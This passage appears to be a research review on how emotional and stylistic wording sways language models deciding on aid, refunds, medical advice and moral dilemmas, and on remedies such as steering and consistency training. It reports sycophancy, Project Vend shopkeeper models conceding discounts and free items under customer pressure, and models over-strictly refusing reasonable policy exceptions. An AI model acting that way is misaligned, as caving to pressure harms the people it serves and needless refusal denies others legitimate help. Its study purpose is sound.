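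*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, states that Claude should appeal to people's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. This rule governs how Claude influences others, but it would also be a sensible standard for what influences Claude. Elena's letter is accurate, because her fear is real, but her fear isn't relevant to which of two equally sick people should have the operation.

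Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, mentions that the constitution advises Claude on difficult tradeoffs, such as balancing honesty with compassion. The company prefers judgment to fixed rules in most such cases. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the new version moved from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles, but kept absolute bans on a few things, such as helping to make biological weapons.

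OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. The Spec now has five central values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). David is affected as much as Elena, so a model that cares in this sense has to consider him even though his letter is short.

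The Spec also addresses how models should respond to a user's feelings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that models should not tell people what they seem to want to hear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage saying the model should consider both what a user wants immediately and how they might respond after learning more or thinking longer. For example, the model can tell someone about to send an angry email that they might regret it, but it should not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as their actual decision. Therefore, if a charity worker reads Elena's letter and wants to approve her at once, the model should point out that David's prognosis is the same, then let the worker decide.

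According to Mowshowitz, the Spec lists manipulation by third parties as one of the risks. When the charity is the user, an applicant is a third party. A sincere letter isn't manipulation, but the model is still supposed to work for the charity, not for whichever applicant writes the most effective letter.

OpenAI leaves much of the moral question to whoever is using the model. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality" very broadly. So if a charity has a lawful policy of prioritizing parents of young children, the model should generally apply it, and Elena's daughter becomes relevant. Without such a policy, the model shouldn't invent one because a letter mentions a child.

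Mowshowitz criticises the new Spec for dropping guidance about kindness and loving humanity, which OpenAI had described as style. He also thinks many of its new examples have obvious answers, so a model would learn little from them about hard cases where the five values conflict. Both documents are statements of intent. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

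### A test: write the facts down plainly

To find out whether a shift in a model's answer is a mistake, list the facts in the emotional version, state them in plain words, and see whether any of them supports the different answer. For Elena's letter, the list might look like this:

| What Elena describes | The plain fact | Is it a reason to choose her? |
|---|---|---|
| Lying awake listening to her heartbeat | She sleeps badly | Only if it shows that she is sicker than her records suggest |
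| Fearing that her daughter won't remember her | She has a three-year-old child | Only if the charity gives priority to parents and David has no young children |
| Being frightened | She is afraid of dying | No, because David has the same reason to be afraid |

The list also shows that the charity doesn't know how David sleeps or whether he has children, because nobody asked him. He may sleep just as badly as Elena and have three children. The charity should ask both applicants the same questions before counting either fact in Elena's favour.

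The model should then choose again from the plain facts, several times and with the applicants in both orders. If it no longer favours Elena, her wording probably caused the preference. If it still favours her, the charity has to judge whether it wants to count the remaining difference. This test is more reliable than asking the model why it chose her, because it could give her daughter as the reason even if the style of the letter determined the choice.

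The plain version has to keep every relevant fact. In the hostage dilemma, it should still state that the gang may be hurting people now. If the model is then just as willing to kill the gang's leader, it was responding to the harm. Emily from Appalachia would keep her advantage over the regional statistics because she is in greater danger. The puppy buyer's joy would be left out, since it isn't a relevant fact.

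When a user is in distress, the test should apply to the substance of a reply, not its tone. If a model would condemn a stranger for hiding a connection to the defendant while on a jury, it should also tell a sad juror who did the same that it was wrong, though it may have good reason to ask first how the juror is coping.

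## How could this sensitivity be exploited, and who would lose?

When a model allocates money, care or attention, people could try to get more by making their requests more emotional. If the budget is fixed, any gain would leave less for people who write plainly. No published study appears to have measured this loss in a system that makes real allocations. In the closest tests, models gave things away under social pressure, and a message's style could change their advice, but these tests don't show that a sad story reliably gets the writer more.

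People could exploit this sensitivity wherever a model reads a personal account before making a decision or recommendation. A grant applicant can describe a child's hunger, a customer can explain a late return with a death in the family, and a patient can describe pain more vividly. Someone filing a complaint or lawsuit might seem more credible by dwelling on how badly the other side behaved, since all the models Liu tested judged a student more favorably when a classmate had broken her iPad.

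Some of these writers would be manipulating the model on purpose. But even when nobody intends any manipulation, applicants who write briefly, in simple words or in a second language can lose out to natural storytellers. A charity can deter liars by checking their claims, but that doesn't help an honest applicant who writes badly.

Emotional appeals may also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, in which case the victims may be people who never wrote to it.

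### What a 7% advantage would cost

In Raiyan's donation experiment, the average gift was about 7% larger for the named child than in response to statistics, and Kimi K2.5's was about 37% larger. Suppose a charity has $1 million for 1,000 equally needy applicants, half of whom write movingly, and a model divides the money in the same proportions.

| Advantage of a moving letter | Each moving writer gets | Each plain writer gets | Plain writer's loss |
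|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 7% (all models) | $1,034 | $966 | $34 |
| 37% (Kimi K2.5) | $1,156 | $844 | $156 |

As more people write moving letters, each of them also gains less and each plain writer loses more. With a 7% advantage and 100 moving letters, each moving writer gains about $64 and each plain writer loses $7. With 900 moving letters, the gain falls to $7 and the loss for each of the 100 remaining plain writers rises to $60.

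Language models may make such letters common. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), 658 people divided a fixed bonus among donation appeals, and appeals written by a language model raised slightly more than those written by people. Whether a model or a person wrote the appeal explained only about 0.2% of the variation in gifts, but a model's appeal costs almost nothing to produce. Applicants who write poorly could use a model too, so the losers might increasingly be people who don't have one or don't realise that style matters.

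A small advantage can matter more when applicants get either everything or nothing, as with a heart operation. Suppose applicants' scores follow a bell curve and a moving letter raises a score by 0.22 standard deviations, the overall d in the donation experiment. If 10% of applicants with plain letters clear the cutoff, about 14% of those with moving letters will, which makes their chances more than 40% better.

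These sums illustrate the stakes but aren't estimates of real losses. The gifts were hypothetical, the figure for Kimi K2.5 is based on few answers, and the two kinds of appeal differed in more than emotion. Nobody has shown that a model would divide a real budget in the same proportions. Lukk likewise warns that the FairFund-Bench results don't support firm conclusions about any particular deployment.

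Applicants may get more money by inventing a fact than by writing in a sad tone. In Lukk's test, applicants with a stigmatised problem received hundreds of dollars more if they mentioned a step towards recovery. A model given only the letter can't verify that someone has been sober for 30 days, so liars could collect that money, and honest applicants who are recovering but don't think to mention it would miss out.

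### The shop that gave too much away

Customers talked a model into real concessions in Anthropic's *Project Vend*. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack.

The employees cajoled the model into issuing many discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. When someone questioned the 25% staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff, the model called this an excellent point and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

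Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a longer trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, better tools, and another Claude agent as the shopkeeper's manager. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the manager tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item instead of part of it. It rejected more than 100 of the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many.

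Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful led them to make decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". The AI manager was not an effective check on this because it ran on the same model as the AI shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

The reports describe bargaining, false claims and persistent requests, but no hard-luck stories. So Project Vend shows that a model can give in to social pressure when real money is at stake, but not that descriptions of suffering move it. Many of the customers were also looking for the model's weaknesses for fun. The shop bore the losses, but an ordinary business might recover them by raising prices for everyone, including customers who never ask for favours.

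### Do service agents reward upset customers?

*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) tested service agents on 40 product returns that each depended on an unclear clause in Amazon's policy, such as what counts as "unused". Ten simulated customers with different personalities pursued every return with each of GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6 35B, for a total of 1,600 conversations. Another model then judged how far each result served the customer's goals and the company's interests.

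Customers high in neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions, did slightly better relative to the company (a correlation of 0.11), as did extraverted customers (0.08). Agreeable customers did slightly worse (−0.05). The largest of these correlations accounts for only about 1% of the variation. The 1,600 conversations are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they involved only ten customers, who differed in age, income, purchase history and manner of speaking as well as personality.

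The agent's assigned personality had a clearer effect. With all four models, "very helpful" agents refused returns less often than "direct" ones. Asking again might also work better than sounding upset. When Borkakoty and colleagues repeated the same cases, two runs ended in the same outcome only 29% of the time for GPT-OSS-120B and 70% for GPT-4.1. If a company lets customers restart a conversation, a persistent customer could keep trying until the agent agrees, without making an emotional appeal.

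Models can also be too strict. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) found that they refused exceptions to a stated policy far more often than people did, even when the exception was buying flour for one cent more than a friend's spending limit. They were more flexible about customer service than about most other subjects, but still generally stricter than people. These results may differ from Project Vend's because the tests gave the model an explicit rule, while the shopkeeper had a general aim of making a profit and customers who could keep asking.

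Strictness also harms some people. A customer who missed a deadline because they were in hospital has a relevant reason for an exception, and a model that ignores it makes a mistake.

Some designs make emotion part of the decision. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) simulates formal complaints and prompts the agent to think about the customer's "main concern, emotion, and expected outcome" before it replies. The agent can offer a refund, compensation or a goodwill gesture. A "significant customer impact" can justify the gesture, and the customer's own account may be the only evidence of that impact. An agent that gave more to customers who sounded upset might just be following its instructions.

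An agent can respond to a customer's emotions without breaking company policy. In an example from *EIBench* (2026), a simulated customer demands a full refund 35 days after a purchase, though the policy allows only 14, and threatens to leave bad reviews. The original model repeated the policy every turn and left the customer more upset. After training in emotion management, the model acknowledged the customer's feelings, asked what was wrong and offered a solution within the policy, which the customer accepted.

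None of these tests compares the same claim with and without a hard-luck story. To do that, a researcher could send an agent two identical late returns, one with a sad but irrelevant story and the other with a neutral story of the same length.

### Patients who write differently

Emotional writing can also hurt the writer, as when a model validates a distressed user's mistaken belief. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) found in *The Medium is the Message* that emotional writing can change medical advice. They edited 61 messages from simulated cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit, aiming to keep the clinical facts the same. One edit made the language "colorful", to imitate a patient with a dramatic manner. Others made the language more uncertain, added exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, or put everything in lower case.

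GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and the medical model Palmyra-Med then answered the messages. The table shows how the edits affected whether the models told patients to manage their condition at home. A model's advice can change when it answers the same message twice, so the figures are percentage points above that variation.

| Edit | Advice changed | Changed towards less care | Less care, against clinicians' judgment |
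|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Dramatic wording changed the advice most often, and most often led models to wrongly tell patients to stay at home. But only about half of the extra changes were towards less care, which suggests that the other half were towards more. This would explain why the edits didn't change the models' overall accuracy on these messages. Dramatic patients seem to get less predictable advice rather than consistently less care. With lower case, which has nothing to do with emotion, nearly all the extra changes were towards less care.

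Gourabathina and colleagues caution that they don't expect any particular edit to push advice reliably in one direction. They used Llama 3 8B to write the dramatic versions, which were slightly longer than the originals and, on an automatic measure of sentiment, slightly less negative. Some of the rewrites may therefore have made the symptoms sound less serious.

Human clinicians may respond to style too, but *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compared them with models on similar questions and found that changes in gender and style affected the models' treatment recommendations more. If a model replaced a clinician, the way a patient writes could therefore matter more than it does now.

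The typos and extra spaces were partly meant to represent patients with limited English, but someone writing in a second language is more likely to use simple vocabulary and unusual grammar than extra spaces. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic differences in wording. It tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 60 low-risk health questions in English and Chinese. The questions were worded in two ways, one technical and well organised, the other simpler and less structured to suggest low health literacy.

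Another model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how much important information it left out. Asking in simpler language raised this score by 0.12 points on average and also made answers less complete and less useful for deciding what to do next. Medically trained reviewers checked 230 answers and found no factual errors.

The effect is small. The best and worst models differed by 0.79 points, so a patient's choice of model mattered much more than their wording. A model might reasonably give a simple answer to a simple question, but it should still explain when to see a doctor. Chinese questions received slightly fuller answers than English ones overall, so English speakers don't always have an advantage. However, Xu and colleagues didn't test Chinese speakers who struggle to write in English.

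These studies show that people can lose out because of how they write, even when nobody is manipulating the model. They didn't test whether plain writers lose out to better storytellers, because each patient asked for advice separately rather than competing for a limited number of appointments.

### Influence through training data

Text that a developer uses for training can affect a model's answers to everyone, whereas an emotional letter affects one decision. *Assert, don't describe* (Brazilek and Dunn, 2026) tested which features of writing about animals have this effect, using 1,000 pairs of short passages, 100 for each of ten features. In one pair, a worker finds an animal in a ventilation shaft, which is "trembling, frightened" in one passage and "motionless" in the other. In another pair, people have either a "moral duty" to free trapped animals or a "protocol" for doing so.

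For each feature, they trained one copy of a base model on the 100 passages that had it and another copy on the 100 that lacked it. They repeated this five times with each of two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. Each copy then compared two prepared answers to 50 questions about animals, one favouring animal welfare and one acknowledging the concern but reaching a different conclusion. Its preference score was

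preference = average log probability per token of the pro-welfare answer − the same average for the other answer,

where a token is a word or piece of a word. The table shows how much higher the score was after training on passages with each feature than on passages without it.

| Feature of the training passages | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.19 | +0.01 (not significant) |
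| Moral vocabulary | +0.17 | +0.07 |
| Emotion words | +0.17 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Evaluative language | +0.16 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Story structure | +0.16 | +0.03 |
| Severe harm | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| Events happening now | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Hedging | −0.14 | −0.10 |

Writing in the first person made no significant difference to either model. Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position from text that asserts it, but only the scene from text that describes one. They advise people who write about animal welfare to state their view openly.

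The results support part of this advice. Moral vocabulary strengthened the pro-welfare preference in both models, while sensory detail weakened it. But describing severe suffering also strengthened the preference, and had the largest such effect of any feature in Mistral 7B. The passages about certainty also don't all assert a value. In the published example, sensors have "conclusively confirmed" that an animal is trapped, which is a factual claim. So the results don't show a simple contrast between asserting a value and describing suffering.

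The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of emotional wording. An animal "bleeding from deep lacerations" is worse off than one resting calmly, and "frightened" describes a mental state, which "motionless" does not. Some of the change may be a response to the animals' condition rather than to the wording.

Emotional passages did not make either model much more favourable to animals. Both models already preferred the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions. Llama's preference score started at 0.77 and fell to 0.66 after training on passages with emotion words and to 0.49 after training on passages without them. Training on passages with moral vocabulary raised the score to 0.89.

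Companies and political groups could use these findings as well as animal advocates, by publishing large amounts of text asserting their own positions in the hope that developers would train on it. Groups with less capacity to publish would lose, as would users who ask about diet or pets without knowing that someone had tried to influence the answer. But 100 passages are a large influence when a small model trains on nothing else in its final stage, and the same passages might have no detectable effect among the trillions of words used to train a leading model.

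## What makes models less easily swayed?

Researchers have not found a method that makes models ignore irrelevant emotion while still responding to the facts it may reveal. Asking models to reason about cost-effectiveness removed their average preference for a named child, but it did so by telling them what to value. Teaching them about the bias made it worse. Other methods reword the prompt, retrain the model or alter its activations. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from tests of sycophancy rather than tests of decisions about whom to help.

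| Remedy | What it changes | Result so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness reasoning | The rule for deciding | Removed the average preference for a named child | Overrides other reasons to help someone |
| Teaching models about the bias | What the model has just read | Widened the gap | Less money for statistical victims |
| Side-by-side comparison | Which cases the model sees together | The named child still got nearly twice as much | All the cases must be ready at once |
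| Activation steering | Activations inside the model | Moved moral choices in both directions in one small model | Needs access to the model, and can harm its moral judgment |
| Neutral restatement | The wording the model answers | Less sycophancy, but no test on allocating help | Can lose relevant facts |
| Consistency training | The model itself | Less sycophancy, but no test on emotional appeals | Weakens helpful cues too |
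| Fixed criteria with human review | What counts, and who decides | Apparently no test | Staff time |

### Step-by-step reasoning can widen the gap

In Experiment 6, Raiyan collected 8,238 answers to the Save the Children appeals. Some prompts gave no instruction about reasoning. Others asked the model to think step by step about the situation and the impact of its gift, about the victims' suffering, or about how many lives each dollar would save.

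| What the model had to reason about | Average gift, named child | Average gift, statistics | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | $3.00 | $2.83 | $0.17 | 0.15 |
| The situation and the gift's impact | $3.26 | $2.84 | $0.42 | 0.41 |
| The victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | $0.29 | 0.28 |
| Cost-effectiveness | $3.15 | $3.23 | −$0.08 | −0.05 |

The general instruction to reason raised gifts to the named child by 26 cents and left gifts prompted by the statistics almost unchanged, whereas dual-process theory predicts that deliberation should weaken the preference for a named victim. Models were told to consider how many people they could help and "the most effective use of charitable dollars", so a passing mention of effectiveness was not enough to remove the preference.

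Reasoning about cost-effectiveness removed models' tendency to give more to the named child, without making them less generous. Gifts prompted by the statistics rose by 40 cents, and gifts to the named child rose by 15 cents.

However, this instruction was to maximise total welfare with limited resources, a moral position that some charities and hospitals reject. A model following it would give the wrong advice to a hospital that treats the sickest patients first, because it would favour the patients who are cheapest to save. The instruction also wouldn't settle the choice between Elena and David, whose operations cost the same and have the same chance of success.

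The models may not have worked out cost-effectiveness, because neither appeal stated what it costs to save a life. They may instead have taken the instruction as a hint to favour the larger group. Appeals that included costs would test this, especially if helping the named child were sometimes the better use of the money. A model that still favoured the statistical appeal in those cases would have replaced a bias towards the named child with a bias towards statistics.

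Raiyan recommends that organisations put a similar instruction in the system prompt, telling the model to consider impact per dollar and the number of beneficiaries, but did not test that wording. In a system that handles individual applications, counting beneficiaries could disadvantage every applicant.

### An effect size of 6.37

Under the general reasoning instruction, LLaMA 3 70B Instruct had a d of 6.37, more than 15 times the figure for all the models together. The figure is so high because the model's answers were consistent, and it doesn't show an extraordinary preference for the child. The model gave every named child $5, and its answers to the statistics can't have varied much either. With a spread of only about 16 cents, a gap of $1 would be enough to produce a d of 6.37.

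Raiyan calls the figure an artefact of the $5 limit, but later cites it as evidence that reasoning strengthens the effect in models trained to be helpful. The same instruction had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS-20B, which gave less to the named child (d = −1.10), and had no effect on Granite 3.3 8B.

Raiyan suggests that the overall increase occurs because, when a model reasons about a suffering child, each emotional sentence it writes makes the next one more emotional. Raiyan acknowledges that nobody has checked this against the reasoning the models wrote.

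The required answer format is another problem for this explanation. It put the donation first and a brief explanation last, even when the prompt told the model to think before answering. If a model followed the format, reasoning could have increased its donation only if it had reasoned separately beforehand. Some models, including DeepSeek R1, routinely do that, so for them even the condition with no instruction involved reasoning.

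Sauter and Schirmer found that reasoning made little difference in their dilemmas, but they did not tell the models what to reason about. What a model reasons about may therefore matter more than whether it reasons, although their dilemmas differ from donation decisions in many other ways.

### Lessons and warm-up exercises

In Experiment 2, with 3,798 answers, Raiyan gave models almost the same lesson that Small and colleagues had given donors, including the example of Jessica McClure. The lesson didn't change the average gift to the named child, but it lowered gifts prompted by the statistics by $0.18, which widened the gap from $0.36 to $0.54. Only GPT-OSS-20B gave less to the named child without also giving less in response to the statistics.

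This is nearly the reverse of the human result, though Raiyan describes it as a close match. The lesson made people give less to Rokia but did not change how much they gave to statistical victims.

The role in the prompt may explain the difference. Raiyan told the models to answer as a person would, then taught them that statistics seldom move people. A model that took both literally would give less to the statistical victims. Running the experiment without the role would show whether the lesson also backfires on a model acting as an ordinary assistant.

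Raiyan's summary of the remedies lists the lesson as lowering d from 0.35 to 0.19, but the gap widened in these results. The 0.19 seems to come from a different comparison, the fall in gifts to statistical victims. Given the spread of answers in this experiment, the reported gaps imply that d rose from about 0.37 to 0.56.

The summary also overstates the benefit of arithmetic. In Experiment 5, with 3,701 answers, models first either solved five arithmetic problems or gave one-word reactions to things such as a newborn kitten. The named child received $2.84 on average after the arithmetic and $3.35 after the feelings task. Gifts prompted by statistics differed by only about ten cents between the two tasks, so the gap between gifts to the child and gifts prompted by statistics was roughly 8 cents after the arithmetic and 49 cents after the feelings task.

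Raiyan reports this as an 84% reduction due to arithmetic, but every group in the experiment was given a task. Experiments 4 and 6 used almost the same prompt without a task, and the named child received $2.94 and $3.00. Compared with those amounts, arithmetic lowered the gift by 10 to 16 cents, while the questions about feelings raised it by 35 to 41 cents. Most of the difference between the two tasks therefore seems to come from the questions about feelings, and an organisation that added arithmetic to its prompts should expect a much smaller benefit than 84%.

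Comparisons between experiments are rough because, even with no remedy, the gap was 16 cents in Experiment 4 and 36 cents in Experiment 2. Some remedies changed the gap by less than this 20-cent difference.

### Seeing both appeals at once

Raiyan also recommends having models judge competing cases together, based on the 3,903 answers in Experiment 4. Models gave an average of $2.94 when they saw only the appeal for a named child, $2.78 when they saw only the statistics (d = 0.14), and $2.85 when they saw both. Raiyan concludes that joint evaluation halves the effect, because the difference between $2.94 and $2.85 has a d of 0.07. But the average for both appeals would probably fall between the other two even if the models still preferred the named child just as much.

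A more direct test had models divide $5 between Rokia and a general fund for the millions affected, or keep some of it. On average, they gave Rokia $2.47 and the fund $1.28, so Rokia got about two-thirds of the donations. They kept $1.31. These averages total $5.06, a larger excess than rounding can explain, so some answers may not have added up to $5 as required.

When a donor has to divide a fixed sum, even a slight preference can lead to a very uneven split, so the $1.19 difference doesn't mean that comparison made the preference stronger. But models that saw both options still clearly favoured the child.

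In Erlandsson's experiments, by contrast, people who saw both projects knew exactly how many patients each would help, and most chose three unnamed patients over one identified patient. Raiyan's models did not know how many people a few dollars to the general fund would help, so the comparison gave them little reason to prefer the fund. Lukk's results suggest that comparison works better when cases are nearly identical, since the typical model divided money equally between requests that differed only in names suggesting race or gender.

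### Changing the activations

Sauter and Schirmer tried activation steering on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the dilemmas in which vivid suffering makes models more willing to break a moral rule. They first recorded the model's activations at the last word of each dilemma, with and without the emotional detail. For a dilemma x, the difference is

u(x) = activations with the emotional detail − activations without it.

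They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to dilemmas in which the detail had changed the model's answer more:

w(x) = the rise in the probability of breaking the rule, or 0 if it did not rise

s = sum of w(x) × u(x) ÷ sum of w(x).

Suppose the emotional detail raises the probability by 0.30 in one dilemma and 0.10 in another, and lowers it by 0.05 in a third. The steering vector s is then three-quarters the first difference and one-quarter the second, and the third counts for nothing. While the model reads a new dilemma, the researchers change its activations at one layer to

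new activations = old activations + α × s,

and rescale the result to its original length. A negative α should reduce the response to emotion and a positive α should increase it.

Sauter and Schirmer built the emotional vector from 106 dilemmas and tested it on 32 others. Without steering, vivid suffering raised rule-breaking by about 2.4 percentage points on the test dilemmas. Each unit of steering strength (α) added 2.6 points to this shift, so an α of about −1 cancelled the average shift. At −5, the fitted line gives a shift of −10.6 points, so the steered model broke the rule less often with the hostages' screams than the unsteered model did without them.

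But the vector may not have changed the model's sensitivity to emotion. Sauter and Schirmer steered the emotional version of each dilemma and compared it with the unsteered original. In a separate check, they steered the originals and found that each unit of α changed rule-breaking by 2.8 points, almost the same amount as in the emotional versions. If a company applied the vector to every prompt, rule-breaking would therefore shift by a similar amount in both versions. At a strength of −5, the fitted lines put the emotional version 10.6 points below the unsteered original and the steered original about 15 points below it, so vivid suffering would still raise rule-breaking by about 4.5 points.

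The vector seems to change how willing the model is to break rules in general. The weighting may encourage this, because it favours dilemmas in which the model moved towards breaking the rule. To show that steering reduces sensitivity, researchers would have to steer both versions and check that the gap between them shrinks.

Sauter and Schirmer report that steering lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, language and ethics by an average of 1 to 3 percentage points. The drop was larger on commonsense moral judgments, one of the five parts of the ethics test, where the model's score fell from 70.8% to 58.6% with the emotional vector at a strength of −5, but by only 1.4 points at −1. Two of the other four parts stayed at about 50%, the score expected from guessing, at every strength, so they could not reveal any damage and made the average drop look smaller.

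The researchers also tried system prompts, telling the model either to keep "a professional and objective distance" from the emotional aspects of a case or to give people's distress significant weight. Steering at full strength changed the emotional shift more than the prompts did in both directions. A larger change isn't necessarily better, though, because muting is meant to bring the shift to zero, not below it. Steering has the advantage of adjustable strength, whereas a prompt's effect is hard to predict from its wording.

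Prompting can be used with any model, while steering requires access to the activations, and most companies that buy a model don't have that access. Sauter and Schirmer also warn that their results for one model with 8 billion parameters may not apply to others. Anthropic's work with emotion vectors shows that steering can change the behaviour of a much more capable model, but it didn't test whether steering reduces the influence of an emotional appeal.

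### Restating the case in neutral words

A simpler approach is to remove the emotional wording before the model decides. No published study appears to have tested this on choices about whom to help, but Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested a similar idea on sycophancy in *Ask Don't Tell* (2026). They wrote 40 questions with no settled answer, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They rewrote each question as statements, including "I believe that..." and "I am convinced that...", and gave all the versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

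Replies to the questions showed almost no sycophancy, while replies to the statements showed much more, especially when the user sounded certain. The researchers then tried turning statements back into questions. In one method, the model rewrote the user's statement as a question and answered that. In another, a separate model did the rewriting, so the answering model never saw the original statement.

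| Remedy | Reduction in the odds of a more sycophantic reply |
|---|---|
| Telling the model not to be sycophantic | Divided by about 1.9 |
| The model rewrites the statement as a question | Divided by about 2.6 |
| Another model rewrites it first | Divided by about 5.4 |

Hiding the original wording from the model worked better than telling the model to resist it. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped less than that instruction, so the rewriting has to remove the user's opinion rather than just restate it in the third person.

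Part of the improvement is almost automatic, because a question contains no opinion for the model to agree with or flatter. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of the models being tested, also assigned the scores, which measured sycophancy but not whether the answers were better.

A charity could use the two-model method by having one model list the facts in each application and another choose from the lists. The second model would see that Elena sleeps badly but not her description of listening to her heartbeat. This would automate the plain-facts test, but the first model would decide what is relevant, and the second could not recover a symptom that the first left out. Elena's letter might also sway the first model to list her needs more fully than David's.

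Even careful rewriting can change a verdict, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva found when they retold forum posts from another point of view, so the charity would need to check a sample of the lists against the letters. Dubois and colleagues add that rewriting could change a user's meaning, particularly in medical or mental health conversations, and that reducing sycophancy too much could make a model seem less empathetic when someone needs support.

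### Training for the same answer

Consistency training aims to teach a model to ignore irrelevant cues, such as a user saying which answer they prefer. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) have the model answer a prompt without the cue, then train it to give the same answer when the cue is added. They call this bias-augmented consistency training. Because the model supplies its own answers, nobody has to write the correct ones.

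Another version, activation consistency training, works on the model's activations instead of its words. It minimises

the average of (activations with the cue − original activations without the cue)²

across the model's layers and the words that follow the cue. An earlier test showed why this might work. When the researchers temporarily replaced the activations of the small model Gemma 2 2B with those from the prompt without the cue, the share of answers that avoided sycophancy rose from 49% to 86%.

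Both kinds of training made Gemini 2.5 Flash and several Gemma models less sycophantic with little loss of general knowledge. Irpan and colleagues did not test emotional appeals. To adapt the method, a developer could pair Elena's letter with a plain list of the same facts and train the model to make the same choice from the letter as it does from the list. The model's choice from the list would have to be right, because the model would learn to repeat it even if it was a mistake.

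Later work found a more serious problem: the training can make models less likely to follow correct hints as well as wrong ones. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four versions of the training on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using multiple-choice questions with hints such as "I believe the answer is B". All four versions reduced the influence of correct and wrong hints by about the same amount. On questions that a model got wrong without a hint, the original models followed both kinds more than half the time, and the trained models followed both far less often.

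The training's effect also depended on where the hint appeared. During training, the researchers placed every hint before the question. Among hints that were about equally persuasive before training, activation consistency training removed 82% of Llama's tendency to follow wrong hints placed before the answer options, but only 17% for those placed after the options. If training on emotional letters worked the same way, a model that learned to ignore a sad opening might still respond to a plea in the last line.

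Another version handled changes of position better in Llama. It rewards the model for choosing the suggested answer about as often with the hint as without it. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) introduced this approach. It would suit decisions about aid, where we might want Elena to win as often with her letter as with a plain list of facts. But this version still reduced the influence of correct hints.

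Gupta and colleagues tried to teach the difference by making the training answers depend on whether the hint was correct, but this mostly weakened the training. They also describe an experiment, reported in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), in which consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic. A model that already favours applicants with moving letters might therefore need careful testing after such training as well as before.

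*Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal et al., 2026) rewards models separately for resisting pressure and for staying faithful to the evidence they receive. This reduced sycophancy in all five models trained, by up to 17 points on a test with kinds of pressure absent from training. This design is more promising for emotional appeals because it treats ignoring a plea and noticing a fact as different skills. A developer would still have to decide which parts of a letter are pleas and which are facts.

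### Written criteria and a human reviewer

An organisation can also limit a letter's influence by setting the criteria in advance. A charity might tell the model to score medical urgency, chance of success and cost, and have a member of staff approve the result. The experiments on judging offer some indirect support, since GPT-4o followed precedent and disregarded sympathy for the defendant in a war crimes appeal. No published study appears to have tested whether fixed criteria and human review make a model's allocation of aid less sensitive to emotional writing.

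A model still has to use judgment when it applies criteria, so it could score Elena's urgency higher than David's because her fear makes the same illness seem worse. The charity could check for this by having the model score plain versions of a sample of letters and comparing the scores.

A human reviewer could notice a relevant fact that the criteria leave out, such as that an applicant has nobody to care for them after surgery. But the reviewer might also be moved by the letters, or approve the model's choice without much thought. The charity could show the reviewer the plain facts first, ask for a decision, and then show the letters. To change the decision, the reviewer would have to name the new fact that justified the change.

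A researcher could test this by giving the same applications to a model alone, a model with criteria, and a model with criteria and a reviewer. Each applicant's letter would be emotional in half the trials and plain in the rest. The researcher would measure how much the emotional version improved an applicant's chances and how often each system missed a relevant fact.

### When the correction goes too far

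A remedy can overcorrect, so that a model undervalues people because someone has described them vividly. Prompts meant to reduce sycophancy can overcorrect in a similar way. *SWAY* (2026) found that instructing models not to let the user's premise influence the answer increased sycophancy in some of them. Worked examples of setting the user's assumption aside brought most models' sycophancy scores close to zero. But Claude Haiku, which already leaned slightly against users' views with a score of −0.08, fell to −0.37.

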